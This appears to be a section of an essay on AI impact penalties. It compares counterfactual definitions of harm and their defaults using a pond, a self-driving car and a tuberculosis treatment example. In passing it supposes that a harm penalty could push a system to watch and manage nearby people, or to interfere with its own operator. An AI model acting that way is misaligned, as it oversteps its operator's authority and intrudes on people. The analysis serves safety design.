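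Richens and colleagues offer their own counterexample to the definition of harm that Beckers and colleagues propose. A soldier is drowning in a river watched by two enemy sharpshooters. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we freeze the fact that the sharpshooter waiting for a rescue held his fire, then a rescue would have saved the soldier. The officer's inaction therefore counts as harm under that definition, even though the soldier was going to die whatever the officer did. The frozen scenario is unrealistic in the same way as the one where Halpern's train vanishes at the switch. Beckers and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem for causation in general and set it aside.

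They are less apologetic about counting failures to help as harm. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, and Eve then robs him. Eve wouldn't have dared if he had been holding a club. On their definition, Alice's decision harmed Bob. They say this doesn't make her blameworthy, because something can cause harm without being to blame, as a forest fire can. Richens and colleagues say instead that she only failed to benefit him.

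The distinction matters more in a penalty, which affects the AI whether or not anyone calls it blame. If a child falls into the pond and the pump system doesn't sound the alarm, a stepwise baseline gives no penalty. The definition of Beckers and colleagues counts the silence as harm if the child's survival is the default, so designers wouldn't need to add a separate reward for rescues. But the system would also be responsible for every other misfortune it could have prevented, which could give it a reason to watch and manage everybody nearby.

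The definitions also treat repaired damage differently. If Alice steals money from Bob and Eve reimburses him, Bob is back at his default, so Beckers and colleagues find no harm. Richens and colleagues can measure the direct effect of the theft, excluding Eve's repayment, and count the full amount stolen as harm. An AI that expects people to repair the damage it causes should probably be judged by Richens and colleagues' definition.

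Beckers and colleagues' definition is much harder to compute because it may require checking every alternative action and every set of facts that could be held fixed. They expect most practical models to have only a few variables, but Richens and colleagues point out that even their drug model allows a continuous range of doses.

### Three defaults for one pond

Both definitions can replace the absence baseline in the pond example. Let the neighbours' well-being equal the units of water left, and let the penalty be 1 per unit of harm. A backup pump again runs only if the system doesn't, and the system is considering draining all 100 units for the usual 10.

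| Default | Richens and colleagues, total effect | Richens and colleagues, direct path | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The system is absent | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| The system pumps out only 20 units | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The neighbours are owed 60 units | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the top row, the total effect repeats the original mistake, and the direct path fixes it by keeping the backup off. The zero in the last column is more surprising, since Beckers and colleagues do count the system as the cause of the empty pond. But if the default is whatever the neighbours would have had without the system, that is also an empty pond, and nobody can end up worse off than that. A good test of contribution therefore doesn't help if the default still assumes that the backup would have emptied the pond.

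If the default is another action, the backup no longer affects the measured harm, because it stays off whenever the system runs. In the last row, Richens and colleagues need a default action that leaves 60 units, such as pumping out 40. Beckers and colleagues can use 60 directly as the default, even if no action would leave exactly 60. In a dry year, when the pond starts with only 40 units, draining it would count as a harm of 40.

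An owed level also removes the incentive to copy the contractor from earlier, because the system gets no penalty for leaving extra water. But the system can take the first 40 units without penalty, and any frogs that needed a full pond are unprotected unless someone has set a default for them too.

The table doesn't show that if the system stays off, the backup drains the pond. If the system's only options are to drain the pond or stay off, staying off harms nobody, because the pond ends up empty either way. Suppose it could also run without pumping, which would keep the backup off. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, staying off is now a harm of 60, and the system does best by running without pumping. That result is welcome if the company had no right to the water, but otherwise the system is interfering with its own operator.

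Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar argument about a self-driving car. The car detects a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, but its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take control. It steers into a safety fence, which injures him less badly than the collision would have. If the default action is to do nothing, the car only benefited him. If the default level is an uninjured Bob, the car harmed him, but not "strictly". They call harm strict only when the alternative wouldn't have been even worse. Bob says he would have steered around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him.

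### A default that keeps moving

Later work has used both kinds of default. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) adapts the formula of Richens and colleagues to software that helps experts with classification. Its default is the expert working alone, which is an absence baseline for one product. It uses data on how experts performed without the software to reason about how they would have performed with it, so designers can estimate limits on the harm before deployment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) instead uses a default level of well-being to express harm in a safety specification. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) formalises both approaches in terms of the AI's own model of the world, which is also where an AI's mistakes about harm would occur.

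*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines the harm rate as the share of people who do worse under the action that is better on average, and also measures how much they lose.

Counting people can go wrong when there are more than two options. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) give an invented example with three ways to manage latent tuberculosis. They rank the outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

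| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A hospital that switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

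The hospital ends up here because each new treatment becomes the default for the next comparison, much as a stepwise baseline comes to include each action the AI takes. If it had compared every treatment with no treatment, it would have stopped at the strong antibiotics. The example also depends on counting patients instead of measuring how much each one gains or loses. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility, so their measure can't produce a cycle like this if benefits and harms have equal weight.

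Sawant and Stensrud would define harm as a fall in average utility, which always gives a consistent ranking. With the ranks as utilities, all three options have an average utility of 3.5. But this definition loses the distinction Richens and colleagues started from, because Treatments 1 and 2 both save 80% of patients and would again look equally safe. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, trace the dispute to different readings of "first, do no harm", based on different kinds of utility function.

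### Do designers have to specify values after all?

The pond table points to an objection to using either definition in an impact penalty:

1. A definition of harm gives the right answers only with the right default.
2. Choosing the right default means deciding what people are owed or may reasonably expect.
3. So designers who build the definition into a penalty have to specify norms.
4. But the point of an impact penalty was to avoid having to specify what people value.
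5. So a penalty repaired in this way has lost its point.

Beckers and colleagues give good evidence for the first premise. In one case, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. In another, he considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The two cases can have the same causal structure and utilities, but many Americans would say that he harmed the waiter, and nobody would say that he harmed Robin. Only the default differs, and in countries where waiters don't expect tips, the default is the same too.

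The second premise is also hard to deny. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing a default and expect reasonable people to disagree. In one of their examples, a hospital uses software that is better than doctors overall at finding brain tumours, but it misses an operable one and the patient dies. The family's default is diagnosis by a doctor, who would probably have found the tumour. The hospital instead compares the death with what could have happened under its policy of using the software, which it considers the best available. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is asking, as with the choice of a control group in a trial.

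The fourth premise is only partly true, because people always had to choose the measurements for the penalty. A default of 60 units is also far simpler than a full theory of human values, since it is one number, which the neighbours may have in a contract. But a powerful AI affects a great many things, most of which no contract covers.

Krakovna replies to this kind of worry that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects the AI didn't cause, so that the AI has no reason to prevent them. If someone would have died even if nobody had ever deployed the AI, that death isn't part of the AI's impact. Saying what should happen usually requires human input about the particular situation, which impact penalties generally try to avoid.

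On this view, the measure of distance captures how bad an effect is, so the baseline doesn't have to. Running over a pedestrian closes off more future options than startling a pigeon, so it counts as a larger change. A critic asked how an AI using such a measure would choose between running over a person, some pigeons and some cats. Krakovna agreed that impact penalties probably need some knowledge of which outcomes are worse, but thought an AI might learn this by observing how people have arranged the world.

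*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* relies on the similar observation that people have spent a long time improving their surroundings, so the present state of the world carries information about what they want. The paper counts an AI's performance as harmful if it falls below the value of the world with no AI deployed. The further it falls towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences, the more catastrophic it is. The performance of a robot that knocks over a vase, for example, is only slightly below the value of the world with no AI.

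Both values come from the designer's true preferences, which nobody has written down. That is acceptable in a definition meant for proving theorems about AI, but an AI must be able to calculate any penalty built into it. The definition also has the original problem with backups, because it uses an absence baseline.

Krakovna's reply works for the golf clubs and the tip, because designers can apply an impact penalty without deciding whether Batman behaved badly. It doesn't work for the backup pump, where the baseline fails to serve the purpose Krakovna gives it, because it filters out an effect that the AI did cause. Designers can notice that mistake without deciding what the neighbours are owed, and they can correct it by holding the backup off in the baseline.

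Designers need a view of each person's default level when they want to make exceptions, for example to let the AI cure patients or use water that would soon be lost to drought. A designer who wanted no exceptions could penalise every large change the AI contributed to, without choosing a default level for anyone, but the AI would then be penalised for curing patients.
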